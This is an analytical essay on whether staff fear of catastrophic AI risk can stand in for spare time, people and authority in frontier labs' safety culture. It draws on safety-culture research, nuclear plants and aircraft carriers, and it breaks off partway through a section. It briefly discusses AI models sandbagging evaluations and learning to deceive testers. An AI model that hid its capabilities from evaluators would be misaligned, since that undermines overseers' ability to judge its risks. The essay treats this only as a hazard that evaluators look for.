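# Can Staff Belief in Catastrophic AI Risk Replace Slack in Building a Generative Safety Culture?

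## What a generative safety culture is and what it asks of a lab

An organisation's safety culture is what its people believe and habitually do about hazards. Researchers developed the idea in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and they call a safety culture generative when everyone looks for hazards, speaks about them and acts on them as a normal part of the job. They usually hold that this requires slack, meaning time, people, computing power or freedom to delay beyond what the current schedule needs. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models, are an unusual test of that view. Many of their staff sincerely fear that their own systems could cause a catastrophe, and they work under constant time pressure. If that fear can do what slack does elsewhere, a lab could be careful even when hurried, but otherwise it may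 be no better protected than any other hurried company.

Suppose an evaluator at one of these labs is finishing the tests on a model that goes on sale in two days. She took the job because she thinks a system like it could one day kill a great many people. In last night's runs, the model did far worse on a set of hacking tasks than it had a week before. The test software may have a bug, or the model may be hiding what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. To find out which, she would need about four days, a colleague who knows the test software, and processors that the product team has already booked. Her fear led her to question a result that someone else might have accepted, but it doesn't give her the time, help, or processors to investigate it.

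Her tests come near the end of a long sequence. Once a lab has trained a model, staff tune it to follow instructions and then test whether it can do dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or carry out AI research by itself. A good evaluator tries to draw out the most the model can do, because an attacker will try to do the same. Staff compare the results with the thresholds in the lab's safety framework, a published policy that ties model capabilities to safeguards. If a model crosses a threshold, the lab needs filters, monitoring of use, limits on access, or tighter security around the model's files. Someone then has to sign off. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe how OpenAI's staff send one report on capabilities and another on safeguards to an internal Safety Advisory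 Group, which makes recommendations to the leadership. Under the Anthropic policy they read, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

### From three types to five stages

Safety culture has no settled definition, as Edwards, Davey and Armstrong (2013) point out in *Returning to the roots of culture*. In one common definition, which appears in *The case for change*, a paper on aviation workers, it is the beliefs and values that employees share about how their organisation manages risk. That is too narrow for this report, because a lab could meet it on beliefs alone. *A useful safety culture framework*, RSSB's guide for Britain's railways, sets out three aspects of safety culture: how people feel about safety (where fear of catastrophe belongs), what they do, and what the organisation has in place.

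In *A typology of organisational cultures*, the sociologist Westrum (2004) sorts organisations into three types by what preoccupies their leaders, and describes how people in each type handle information that suggests something is wrong. In a pathological organisation, people use information as a weapon in struggles over personal power. In a bureaucratic one, they defend rules and departmental turf, so news goes through the standard channels even in a crisis those channels can't handle. In a generative one, the mission comes first, and people get the news to whoever needs it by any route that works. The typology has been used in aviation, nuclear power and medicine.

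DORA's *Generative organizational culture* reprints a table for software teams that compares pathological, bureaucratic and generative organisations. A pathological organisation punishes people who bring bad news, a bureaucratic one neglects them, and a generative one trains them to bring it. After a failure, people in a pathological organisation look for a scapegoat. In a bureaucratic one they look for justice, which still ends with a verdict on a person, and in a generative one they ask what went wrong with the system. Managers in the three types respectively crush new ideas, treat them as a source of problems, and put them to use.

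Westrum also lists six ways an organisation can respond to an anomaly such as the evaluator's odd result. Her superiors could suppress it, encapsulate it by writing it up so that it stays contained and alarms nobody, or issue a reassuring statement. They could also patch the one broken test (a local fix), check every test that might share the flaw (a global fix), or open an inquiry into how the flaw got there. Westrum links suppression to pathological organisations and the last two responses to generative ones. His example of encapsulation is a report on the crash of an ATR-72 airliner in Italy, whose writers took care to avoid blame under pressure from the French aviation industry. No worldwide alert followed, and a second ATR-72 later crashed in Illinois.

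Westrum acknowledges that the evidence includes many case studies but few systematic tests. The best test he cites is Amy Edmondson's study of eight hospital departments, in which the best department reported about ten times as many errors as the worst, and the departments that reported more had supervisors who encouraged openness. He considers the numbers only suggestive, because reported errors are a fraction of the errors that happen. A 1986 study linked cooperation in intensive care to lower mortality, but a follow-up did not confirm the link. Westrum also cautions, importantly for AI companies, that good information flow helps an organisation reach whatever goals it has, and safety may not be the main one.

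Patrick Hudson, a safety researcher at Leiden University, expanded the three types into a ladder of five stages (Flight Safety Australia, *Safety in mind*, 2017). He replaced the bureaucratic stage with a calculative one and added a reactive stage below it and a proactive stage above. Parker, Lawrie and Hudson described the stages more fully in 2006. The attitudes in the table below are based on descriptions in Flight Safety Australia and in CAUL's teaching video *Moving up the Culture Ladder*. The right-hand column applies each one to the lab.

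| Stage | Attitude to safety | What becomes of the odd result |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Safety is a nuisance, and the aim is to avoid getting caught | A manager tells the evaluator to leave it out of the report |
| Reactive | Effort follows accidents | Nobody looks into it until someone misuses the model and the story reaches the press |
| Calculative | Management systems and data take care of hazards | She logs it, the score is under the threshold, and the launch goes ahead |
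| Proactive | People look for the next problem before it arrives | Her team foresaw sandbagging and has a second test ready, but a vice-president decides whether to wait for it |
| Generative | Safety is how everyone does ordinary work | She holds the launch, tells the other teams that day, and her managers find her the processors |

Many careful companies would be content to match the calculative row. But a drop in a model's hacking score could mean that the model has become less safe, and anyone who only compares scores with thresholds would take it as good news. Noticing the possible danger takes someone who is suspicious of the drop and has the slack to investigate it.

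The step from proactive to generative is mostly a shift in power. In a talk published by Safe Work Australia, Hudson says that upper and line managers still hold power at the calculative and proactive stages, but that it passes to the workforce at the generative stage because the workers are the experts who have to do the job safely. Management's job is then to get them what they need. On a literal reading, a lab that gives its evaluators neither authority nor resources isn't generative, however frightened they are. That answers the question about fear and slack only by definition, so it is more useful to break the generative stage into separate behaviours and ask what each one requires.

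The ladder is also a poor measuring instrument, which is another reason to prefer behaviours to rungs. Hudson and Hudson (2021), in *Safety Culture Stories*, call the usual practice of studying culture by questionnaire ad hoc and self-fulfilling, and want researchers to look at what an organisation does as well as what it says. DORA, by contrast, uses a survey that asks people to rate, from 1 to 7, statements such as whether their team actively seeks information, and averages the answers into one score that it considers valid and reliable. That may work for comparing software teams, but people at a frontier lab who care intensely about safety might rate their team highly because they care, whatever happens to the bad news they bring. A single rung also hides differences inside a company. A safety team could work in a generative way within a calculative firm, and Westrum wonders whether such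 a unit ends up as the target of jibes and politics from its neighbours, as happened at a naval laboratory he studied.

### Six behaviours and what each one takes

The table below lists six behaviours that mark the generative stage. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. The ratings are judgements based on how Westrum and Hudson describe the work, and readers who have worked in a lab may disagree with one or two.

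| Behaviour | At a lab | Willingness | Time | Spare people | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking bad news | Running tests that nobody scheduled, to see if the result gets worse | a lot | a lot | some | little |
| Reporting near misses | Writing up a safeguard that failed in-house and hurt nobody | a lot | some | little | little |
| Inquiring into causes | Finding out why the score dropped, after the re-run | a lot | a lot | a lot | some |
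| Sharing information across teams | Telling the security and training teams the same day | a lot | some | little | some |
| Acting before harm | Delaying a release on a suspicion | a lot | a lot | little | a lot |
| Staying uneasy in good times | Doubting a clean set of results after ten smooth launches | a lot | little | little | little |

Willingness matters in every row, which supports the idea that fear can sustain a safety culture, and in two rows it is most of what is needed. The first is unease in good times, which takes almost no resources until it leads to a check, and checks belong to a different row. Fear of catastrophe ought to be very good at producing this unease. Flight Safety Australia lists wariness, a constant readiness for the unexpected, among Hudson's marks of a good culture, and names success as one of the two threats to a company that is trying to climb the ladder.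 People who expect disaster should be slower to relax after a run of quiet launches. The second is reporting a near miss, which needs little beyond a willing reporter, an hour to write, and some assurance that nobody will punish her.

Passing on a warning also takes time. Edmondson found hospitals where staff worked around a problem on the spot and the rest of the system never learned of it. Westrum, summarising her work, says the channels for passing it on were missing, invisible or too slow to use. Those staff may have been willing to report the problem. The recipient needs time too, since a warning that reaches a crowded inbox two days before a launch may not be read or acted on.

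Inquiry is the expensive part of a generative culture. In 1999 a urologist at Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Massachusetts noticed that a patient with prostate cancer had earlier had a negative biopsy, and then came across a second such case. The hospital checked 279 biopsies from two years and found 20 wrong. It then announced that it would hire consultants to review some 6,000 more, reported the problem to the state authorities and wrote 88,000 letters to patients. Westrum presents this as a model of generative response, and it is one, but it also depended on the hospital's resources. One doctor's conscience started the inquiry, but the hospital had to bring in outside experts to finish it, and somebody had to be able to approve the money and the letters. Without such a hospital behind him, an equally conscientious urologist would have had a full clinic the next morning and little means of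 investigating the two cases further.

To act before harm occurs, people need authority above all, and a schedule that can move. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the study of industrial disasters to AI. They argue that catastrophes such as Challenger and Bhopal, commonly seen as freak accidents, came from hazards that were well known beforehand, and that organisations failed to act on those hazards for social, political and economic reasons. They see several preconditions of disaster across the technology industry, including permanent rush and a culture of "no bad news". If they are right, people were already worried before many disasters but had little ability to act.

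A lack of authority also does harm in the earlier rows of the table. During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, managers believed they could do nothing to save the ship if it was damaged, so they made little effort to get photographs of it and even obstructed the people who wanted them. Radiologists who early on recognised the injuries of battered children often did little with the knowledge because they had little influence outside the hospital. Westrum concludes that people's ability to think about a problem often extends only as far as their ability to act on it. So the table's "little" under authority for seeking bad news is probably generous. An evaluator who knows that her results won't affect the launch has less reason to run extra tests, and after a few launches she may stop running them.

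### What conviction is

From here on, "conviction" means staff members' sincere belief that the systems they build could cause a catastrophe. A person with this belief might put the chance at one in a hundred or at one in two.

Belief in catastrophic AI risk is different from motivation, agreement on what to do, and authority. Many engineers work carefully out of professional pride without expecting a catastrophe, while someone convinced of the risk may be too tired to run another test or may decide that the right response is to resign. Two colleagues with the same fear and the same estimate of the risk can still disagree on launch day, when one wants to wait until an odd result makes sense and the other wants to release on time because a less careful rival is a month behind. An evaluator's belief that the model is dangerous, however strong, doesn't give her authority over its release.

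Westrum describes a generative organisation as having alignment (people identify with the mission), awareness (they know what is going on around them) and empowerment (they can speak up and act). Staff belief in catastrophic risk can supply a good part of the alignment, provided that staff understand the mission as preventing the catastrophe they fear. It supplies much less of the awareness. Kroll and colleagues describe a health-care algorithm whose developers worried explicitly about bias but used patients' past costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, the system underestimated their needs, and the developers did not see that their choice of measure was hiding the bias they worried about.

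Kroll and colleagues would go further and reject the fear itself. They think that talk of existential risk from hypothetical future AI draws attention away from how harm arises in real systems of people, incentives and machines, and that the community focused on this risk ignores what safety science has learned. That seems too sweeping, since an evaluator who suspects sandbagging is looking for a concrete flaw in a real test, and her fear led her to look. But their warning about attention is fair, because someone watching for one kind of disaster can miss an ordinary fault.

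Starting with conviction may also be a mistake. DORA cites the management writer John Shook, who says that the way to change a culture is to change what people do first and let their thinking follow. A lab that hires people for their beliefs and hopes the right behaviour will follow is relying on the reverse order.

### What the labs have put in writing

Published frameworks cover little of this. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Culture makes up a tenth of the governance score, and governance a quarter of the total, so culture accounts for only 2.5% of a company's overall score. On culture, Anthropic scored 63%, xAI 58%, OpenAI 20%, Google DeepMind 12% and Meta 3%.

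The culture score has three equal parts: the tone leaders set, risk culture in daily work, and protection for people who speak up. Risk culture is the closest of the three to the generative behaviours, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on it. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, because it promised to build risk awareness into engineers' daily work, interview engineering teams about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 50% for compulsory training in information security, which is very different from actively looking for bad news.

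The promises on speaking up are stronger, at least among the top scorers. Anthropic scored 90% for an anonymous route to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, a way to take complaints about that officer to the board, and a pledge not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but doesn't promise non-retaliation. The firmest commitments therefore protect reporting, one of the behaviours in the table that need the least slack. Time and spare people get less attention, though Anthropic's policy lists overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources" among the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties.

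These scores measure only what labs have written down, and a lab may do far more or far less than that. Stelling and colleagues checked whether each commitment was present, not whether it was good. They read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. They also give a reason to be wary of high scores. xAI, which ranked second of the twelve on culture, released its Grok 4 model without the usual published account of its testing, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

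## Slack: spare time, people, computing power and room to disagree

Slack is whatever evaluators have beyond what their planned work requires, so a lab can give them enough time and people for every scheduled test and still leave them without any. Richard Cyert and James March brought the idea into the study of organisations with *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They used "organizational slack" for the resources a firm has beyond what it must pay to keep its workers, shareholders and suppliers. Some of this surplus goes on wages or dividends that are higher than necessary. In conventional economic theory, a firm at equilibrium has no such surplus, but Cyert and March thought it helped firms stay stable and adapt.

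Factories used to have a lot of slack. Drucker Forum's *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management* describes how workers built up unofficial stockpiles of parts, so they could carry on with their own jobs while someone else fixed a fault in the supply. The stockpiles looked like clutter when deliveries arrived on time, but without them the first late delivery stops the line. The lecture slide *The Concept of Slack* makes the more general point that a system with less slack copes worse with each further interruption.

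Slack is hard to measure. Bourgeois noted in *On the Measurement of Organizational Slack* (1981) that other writers had attributed many effects to it, including less conflict over goals and more office politics, usually without trying to measure it. He proposed several measures, including one based on financial data that is convenient for comparing companies but could badly mislead anyone who applied it to a frontier lab.

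### Why a lab with billions can be short of slack

*How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship* defines slack as flexible resources that a firm can deploy quickly, as opposed to committed ones. A lab that raises billions of dollars may therefore have little slack if it soon promises most of the money to chip suppliers, data centres and staff. The same applies to computing power. The lab is already paying for the processors that the evaluator needs for her re-run, and they appear in its accounts as a large asset, but she can't use them this week because the product team has booked them.

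The essay *another look at slack* also defines slack as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. A constraint binds if it is the one that limits what somebody can do. The evaluator's binding constraints are time and skilled help, not money. If she were given ten million dollars, she would still have two days before the launch, and the only colleague who knows the test software would still be working on something else. She could hire more engineers, but they would need months to learn the software. A lab can buy slack only if it spends the money well in advance and then leaves some of what it bought unused.

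That second step is the difficult one for managers, because an idle processor costs almost as much as a busy one. *In praise of slack* (2001) describes slack as time and people that managers don't constantly hold to measures of short-term efficiency. By that standard, even a lab with a high valuation has no slack if it keeps every processor and engineer fully occupied.

### Three kinds of slack at a nuclear plant

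In a 1993 study of Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station in California, the political scientist Paul Schulman distinguished between resource slack, control slack and conceptual slack. The table gives the equivalent of each in an AI lab, and the last column is a judgement about how far staff belief in catastrophic risk could help.

| Kind | What it is | At a lab | What conviction could add |
|---|---|---|---|
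| Resource slack | Spare time, people, money and equipment | Evaluators with free days, and processors that nobody has booked | Longer hours, for a while |
| Control slack | Freedom to act without waiting for orders | An evaluator who can add a test, or hold a release, on her own judgement | The nerve to use that freedom once she has it |
| Conceptual slack | Room to hold and argue rival views of how the system could fail | One colleague suspects sandbagging, another suspects a bug, and both get a hearing | Possibly less than nothing |

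Authority to stop a release is the most demanding form of control slack, and Diablo Canyon had something close to it. Schulman was on a team that spent more than 100 person-days at the plant over six months, starting in early autumn 1989. *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement* (La Porte and Thomas, 1993) describes what the team learned about refuelling, when workers open the reactor and face a much higher risk of radiation exposure. Radiation protection staff who saw a dangerous practice could halt the work, and were supposed to, until someone had resolved the problem and written it up. Each of the two reactors earned about $2.4 million a day when running, so a halt that delayed the restart could be very expensive. La Porte and Thomas report that stopping the work could be awkward, and they thought it plausible that managers would press staff to fudge the standards.

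The radiation staff evidently also had time to look for problems. One senior manager told the researchers that when government inspectors arrived, he wrote out the plant's four or five most serious problems and invited them to check his solutions. He could do that only because his people had already found the problems. The regulator's power to fine the plant heavily or shut it down also helped. La Porte and Thomas don't claim that other nuclear plants behaved this way.

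Conceptual slack, the least familiar of the three kinds, means that people in an organisation analyse the same system from different perspectives. Psych Safety, a research guide, lists it under the reluctance to simplify that Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld found in high-reliability organisations. These organisations run hazardous systems with very few failures. According to Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, staff at Diablo Canyon reminded themselves that they had not yet experienced, or even deduced, every way the plant could fail. People who accept this have a reason to listen to a colleague with an odd theory. Traficom also mentions adversarial reviews, in which someone is assigned to argue against the accepted explanation. These reviews use up resource slack because they take the critic away from other work.

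Slack also affects what an organisation learns. In *On the Edge*, Marcus and Nichols followed two nuclear power facilities over several years and found that how each distributed attention, knowledge and resources influenced which potential problems people recognised and how they interpreted them. They concluded that organisations can drift toward disaster unless they keep resources where people can use them to learn from unusual events. For a lab, this means that where the slack is matters more than how much there is in total. Free time in a large research department does little for an evaluator who has none, unless someone can move between research and evaluation.

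### Fast crews with backups

The best evidence that people can be both hurried and careful comes from aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed two US Navy carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, through training and across the Pacific. Crews launched and landed jets on a short, moving deck, among live weapons and aircraft refuelling with their engines running. Many of the sailors were about twenty years old. Almost the whole crew changed every forty months, and half the officers left each year. Carriers are therefore a good test of whether commitment and pace are enough to make an organisation safe.

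Carriers had much more than that. When a jet lands, its tailhook catches a cable, and the crew must have set four engines below deck for that aircraft's weight and speed. Too heavy a setting can tear the hook out, and too light a setting can let the plane roll off the deck into the sea. The crew called out the settings, people in two places repeated them, and as many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship listened. The *Enterprise* made its 250,000th such landing in April 1987, after about a million individual settings, without a recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. That record leaves out mistakes that somebody caught in time, and experienced personnel guessed that there had been six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years.

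Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the obligation to suspend flight operations immediately if he saw danger, without asking a superior. Officers might review his decision and even criticise it, but they didn't punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him in public when he was right. The navy gave sailors this permission before any emergency, which was a much stronger safeguard than merely hoping that frightened sailors would speak up.

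A ship has no room for a second crew, so the navy had to find its spare people among those already aboard. One method was to run units below capacity, so that if one failed the others could take over its work. The main method was to train people in jobs besides their own. Most officers could do several jobs in an emergency, and in the ship's combat centre a number of people were watching others work. This is encouraging for labs because it suggests that slack doesn't require many idle staff. A lab could teach three engineers from other teams to run the evaluator's test software, but it would have to give them time to learn it and release them when she needed them.

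Time was the one resource the carriers couldn't extend. On one ship, the navy cut the training period before deployment by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea. They completed it with some help from referees, who adapted the evaluation. But Rochlin and his colleagues saw higher risks to people and equipment, and the crew were openly unhappy with their own performance. The researchers also suspected that an exercise combining two normally separate ones had contributed to the *Enterprise* running aground on a rock off San Diego.

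The shortened training comes close to a natural experiment on whether commitment can replace slack, although it involves only one ship. The crew's commitment made up for the missing two weeks in that they completed the exercise, but they did so at greater risk. An outsider who checked only whether the ship had passed would have concluded that the two weeks were unnecessary. Rochlin and colleagues warn that the navy is a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit that it isn't ready until the situation is well past safe limits. People who care intensely about the mission can hide a shortage of slack from their superiors, and from themselves, by coping with it.

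A lab can borrow only so much from these ships. A carrier crew might set the engines six hundred to a thousand times in a day of heavy flying, and a bad landing is obvious within seconds. A lab releases a major model a few times a year, and nobody may notice a missed danger for months. The evidence is also one-sided. *Organizing for Reliability* recounts that the project began with units of three organisations (the carriers, air traffic control and Diablo Canyon) whose job was to avoid major incidents and which seemed unlike the average organisation. Rochlin and his colleagues acknowledged that they had far to go in comparing these with other organisations. So the studies show that redundancy and the power to stop can go together with speed, but not how many accidents either one prevented.

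### Too much slack

Managers who distrust slack have some evidence on their side. In *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, Nohria and Gulati (1996) argued that slack encourages people to experiment but weakens discipline over their projects, so departments innovate most with a moderate amount. They tested this on 264 functional departments of two multinational corporations. Nohria and Gulati (1997) report that a multivariate analysis of survey data from 264 departments supported this pattern. They explain that people with too little slack avoid any experiment that might fail, while too much makes them complacent and controls lax.

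The lower end of that curve describes the evaluator's problem well. An unscheduled test is an experiment that may find nothing, so a hurried team drops it first. The upper end is harder to apply to evaluation teams, because Nohria and Gulati studied innovation rather than accidents, and in only two companies. The curve also doesn't hold everywhere. *Organizational slack*, an analysis of 529 Taiwanese high-tech companies from 1997 to 2005, found a U-shaped relationship between slack and company performance rather than an inverted U. Neither curve shows how much slack an evaluation team should have.

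But redundancy can cause complacency. Two people who check the same setting may each relax because the other is there, and the pair can then be worse than one careful person. The carriers seem to have avoided this partly because life aboard never settled into a routine. Rochlin and his colleagues blame complacency on stability, routine and lack of challenge, and they describe ships where new officers kept questioning the old chiefs' methods and nearly everyone was teaching or learning a job. Belief in catastrophic risk might also reduce complacency in a lab, since people who expect a disaster are less likely to treat a second check as a formality. The belief would then make slack more useful rather than replace it.

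### What substitution would mean

Let *C* stand for conviction and *K* for slack, each scored from 0 to 10, and let *S* be the amount of good safety work that a lab gets done. If conviction and slack are perfect substitutes, then *S* is a weighted sum:

*S* = *aC* + *bK*

Each extra point of conviction adds *a* to a lab's score, and each extra point of slack adds *b*. A lab that loses a point of slack can make up for it with *b*/*a* more points of conviction, however little slack it has left. If *a* and *b* are both one half, a lab with 9 for conviction and 3 for slack scores 6, the same as a lab with 6 for each.

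If they are perfect complements, *S* is the smaller of the two:

*S* = min(*C*, *K*)

Now the lab with conviction of 9 and slack of 3 scores 3. Raising its conviction to 10 changes nothing, while one more point of slack takes its score to 4. Many real cases lie between these two. If *S* were the square root of *C* times *K*, for instance, the same lab would score about 5.2. More conviction would help it a little, but a lab with no slack would score zero.

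The scores are made up, and only the shape of the formulas matters. Under both the weighted sum and the square root, staff who fear a catastrophe can manage with somewhat less slack than staff who don't, but only under the weighted sum can enough fear make slack unnecessary.

The formula that fits may depend on the task. In an invented example, three evaluators have four days to finish tests that need 120 hours of work. Eight-hour days would give them 3 × 4 × 8 = 96 hours, which is 24 too few. Because they are afraid of what the model might do, they work twelve-hour days instead, which gives them 144 hours, 24 more than they need. Their conviction added 48 hours, as much as one and a half extra colleagues would add on normal hours, so the weighted sum seems to fit this launch.

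The evaluators have supplied their own slack by working evenings, but there isn't much of it. If one odd result calls for a 30-hour re-run, they miss the deadline by six hours and have no free evenings left to make up the time.

Suppose five launches follow one another without a rest, and after each one every evaluator does an hour less useful work a day, because tired people make mistakes and have to repeat tests. The team still works twelve-hour days, but its useful hours fall from 144 at the first launch to 132, 120, 108 and then 96. It only just finishes the third set of tests and doesn't finish the fourth. By the fifth launch, the three evaluators are working 50% longer than normal but getting as much done as they would have in eight-hour days at the start. Two evaluators who never tired would provide the same 2 × 4 × 12 = 96 hours, so fatigue has reduced the team's useful work by as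 much as a resignation would have. The rate of decline is an assumption, and a good holiday between launches might reverse it, but that holiday would be a form of slack. A team that is always short of time may also stop maintaining its tools, which makes the shortage worse.

Some tasks need a second person however long the first one works. Suppose an evaluator misses one dangerous flaw in ten. If a colleague misses flaws at the same rate, and for unrelated reasons, both of them miss one flaw in a hundred. If the first evaluator repeats her own check, she will probably overlook the same flaw for the same reason, and the rate stays near one in ten. In general, the chance that a flaw gets past two checks is

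*P*(both miss) = *p* × *q*

where *p* is the chance that the first check misses it and *q* is the chance that the second check misses it too, once the first has. More hours from the same person may lower *p* a little. Only a different pair of eyes does much for *q*. For this kind of task the smaller-of-the-two formula is nearer the truth, and the same goes for permission to delay a release, which nobody can earn by working until midnight.

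### When everyone fears the same thing

A second person helps less if she thinks like the first. In the invented case above, suppose two evaluators share so many assumptions that the second misses half of the flaws the first missed. Together they miss one flaw in twenty, five times as many as two independent evaluators would. A lab that hires people because they all hold the same belief about AI may therefore gain conviction but lose conceptual slack, because the backups it pays for aren't really independent.

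*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how one officer's independent judgment helped stop a Soviet submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, American warships were dropping depth charges to force the submarine to the surface. It was out of radio contact, and its crew didn't know whether a world war had begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire the torpedo, and on any other submarine in those waters their consent would have been enough. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla, happened to be aboard, and he persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow. All three men served in the same navy and faced the same danger. Arkhipov's presence helped because he judged the situation differently and had the rank to make the captain listen.

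Kroll and colleagues repeat other critics' charge that the community worried about existential risk has "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions". They want organisations to accept and reward curmudgeons, people who criticise everything to an almost pathological degree. The charge is serious for labs that recruit from that community, but it doesn't show that shared fear always produces shared thinking. Two people can agree that an AI system might kill millions and disagree completely about how. The staff at Diablo Canyon shared a belief that they didn't yet know all the ways their plant could fail. A fear that open-ended would protect conceptual slack, the room to disagree.

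Fear of catastrophe becomes a problem when staff fixate on one way it could happen. If everyone on the evaluator's team is sure that models will learn to deceive their testers, they may spend all four days looking for sandbagging while a bug in the test software keeps spoiling other results. A colleague who thought the fear was overblown would probably have checked the software first.

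## The argument that shared conviction is enough

If conviction can replace slack, a lab full of frightened people should behave like a generative organisation even when nobody in it has a free afternoon. The best case for this has four premises:

1. Staff at frontier labs believe that their systems could cause a catastrophe, and most of their colleagues believe it too.
2. People who care about a mission get bad news to whoever needs it.
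3. People with this belief put in effort that nobody pays them for, and they say what they think.
4. An organisation can be fast and generative at the same time.

A supporter can add that frightened staff will create any slack they still need. Managers have a reason to like the argument, since conviction costs a lab far less than slack does. Each premise has evidence behind it, but the evidence often supports a slightly different claim from the one the argument depends on.

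### 1. Staff hold the belief and share it

Some of the industry's leaders have put the belief in writing. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and board member Adam D'Angelo among the signatories. In 2023 Altman also urged the US Senate to introduce federal licences and outside audits, but by 2025 he was telling lawmakers that a requirement for government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He may fear the same hazard as before and have changed his mind only about the remedy, but his signature on the 2023 statement doesn't show whether this is so.

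Staff have been blunter. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. His "we" supports the premise that staff share this belief. But he works among people who chose to study this danger, and he can't speak for those who keep the servers running or sell subscriptions.

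Surveys reach far more people, but most of them don't work at these labs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, starts from their wide disagreement about the risk. It identifies the AI Impacts survey as the largest earlier one, with thousands of respondents who had published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Those respondents work at universities and many kinds of companies, so their answers can't represent the views of OpenAI's or Anthropic's employees.

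In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics object to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as one of its main causes. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, replies that she has also written about the arguments against expecting extinction, and that she doesn't know all her colleagues' beliefs on the subject. If she doesn't know that in a small research group, the head of a company with thousands of employees probably doesn't either.

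An older survey of AI safety and strategy researchers came closer to covering lab staff. The median answers to its two questions about existential risk from AI were 20% and 30%, but no respondent named DeepMind as an employer. People who choose to study a danger also tend to believe in it. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this selection problem about surveys of OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who work on long-term AI. Its author also doubts that someone who names a probability when asked holds the belief in any stable way. An evaluator could write 20% on a form in March and not think of it again before a launch in June, when the lab would need her conviction.

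No published survey appears to have asked the whole staff of a frontier lab how likely they think a catastrophe is. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), published in TIME, covers a report commissioned by the US government that described significant safety concerns among workers at leading labs. One of the report's writers called the level of concern "difficult to overstate". This shows that some lab workers were worried, but not what share of the staff were.

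AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has since opened an anonymous survey to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers awareness of concerns people could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and the channels for disclosing them. The results could show whether worried staff feel able to speak up. They are less likely to show how many staff are worried, because people with a concern have more reason to take part. AIWI also says it won't compare companies.

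Accounts from people close to the labs suggest that belief in catastrophic risk varies a lot among staff. In a comment on the LessWrong post *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, someone who writes as an OpenAI employee argues that most people there have no strong beliefs about where their work is heading and see it as a job, as most people at Amazon see delivery drones. The commenter adds that many people who fear extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that a company which doubles in size every year can't keep everyone in agreement. If that is right, conviction partly undermines the premise that staff share it, since it keeps some of the most convinced people from joining.

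Even Anthropic seems divided. The newsletter thezvi reports that Anthropic's technical staff feel a much greater sense of responsibility than those at other labs, but that much of the company doesn't share it. Some employees expect to muddle through because they think they run things better than their rivals do. These are one writer's impressions from conversations, but they fit the commenter's account better than the idea that fear unites whole companies.

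Agreement about what labs should do isn't evidence of belief in catastrophic AI risk. In GovAI's *New Survey*, 51 of the 92 experts invited from labs, universities and civil society rated fifty statements about what labs should do. They broadly agreed on many of them, but someone could support all of these practices as ordinary good management without expecting a catastrophe.

People who fear much the same AI catastrophe can still disagree completely about whether to stay at a lab, leave it or slow down. Hubinger wrote his post in support of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who was resigning over the race to build superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Coxon called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, where he had also worked, and didn't think it was cutting corners. He left because he expected competition to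 push even a careful company into taking greater risks. Hubinger agreed about the danger and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he thought the company was trying its best. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory of the Pacing the Frontier letter, had much the same fear and wrote that no lab could responsibly go on scaling at full speed for much longer.

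So the premise is probably true of some safety teams. For a whole lab, nobody has shown it.

### 2. Concern for the mission opens the flow of information

Westrum's view that culture follows what leaders care about supports this premise. Leaders show their preoccupations through symbolic acts, rewards and punishments. Staff notice that money and promotion go to those who share these preoccupations, and in time they come to share them too. The preoccupations then shape how staff handle bad news. Westrum calls the link between leaders' preferences and the handling of information a hypothesis, but he bases it on considerable observation.

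His best example is the destroyer USS *Benfold*. Its commander, Michael Abrashoff, encouraged sailors to learn each other's jobs and propose ideas, and he changed the ship's culture within a few months. When the crew dealt with a dangerous fuel leak, they suggested fixing the same fault on every ship in the squadron, though some other captains thought this unnecessary.

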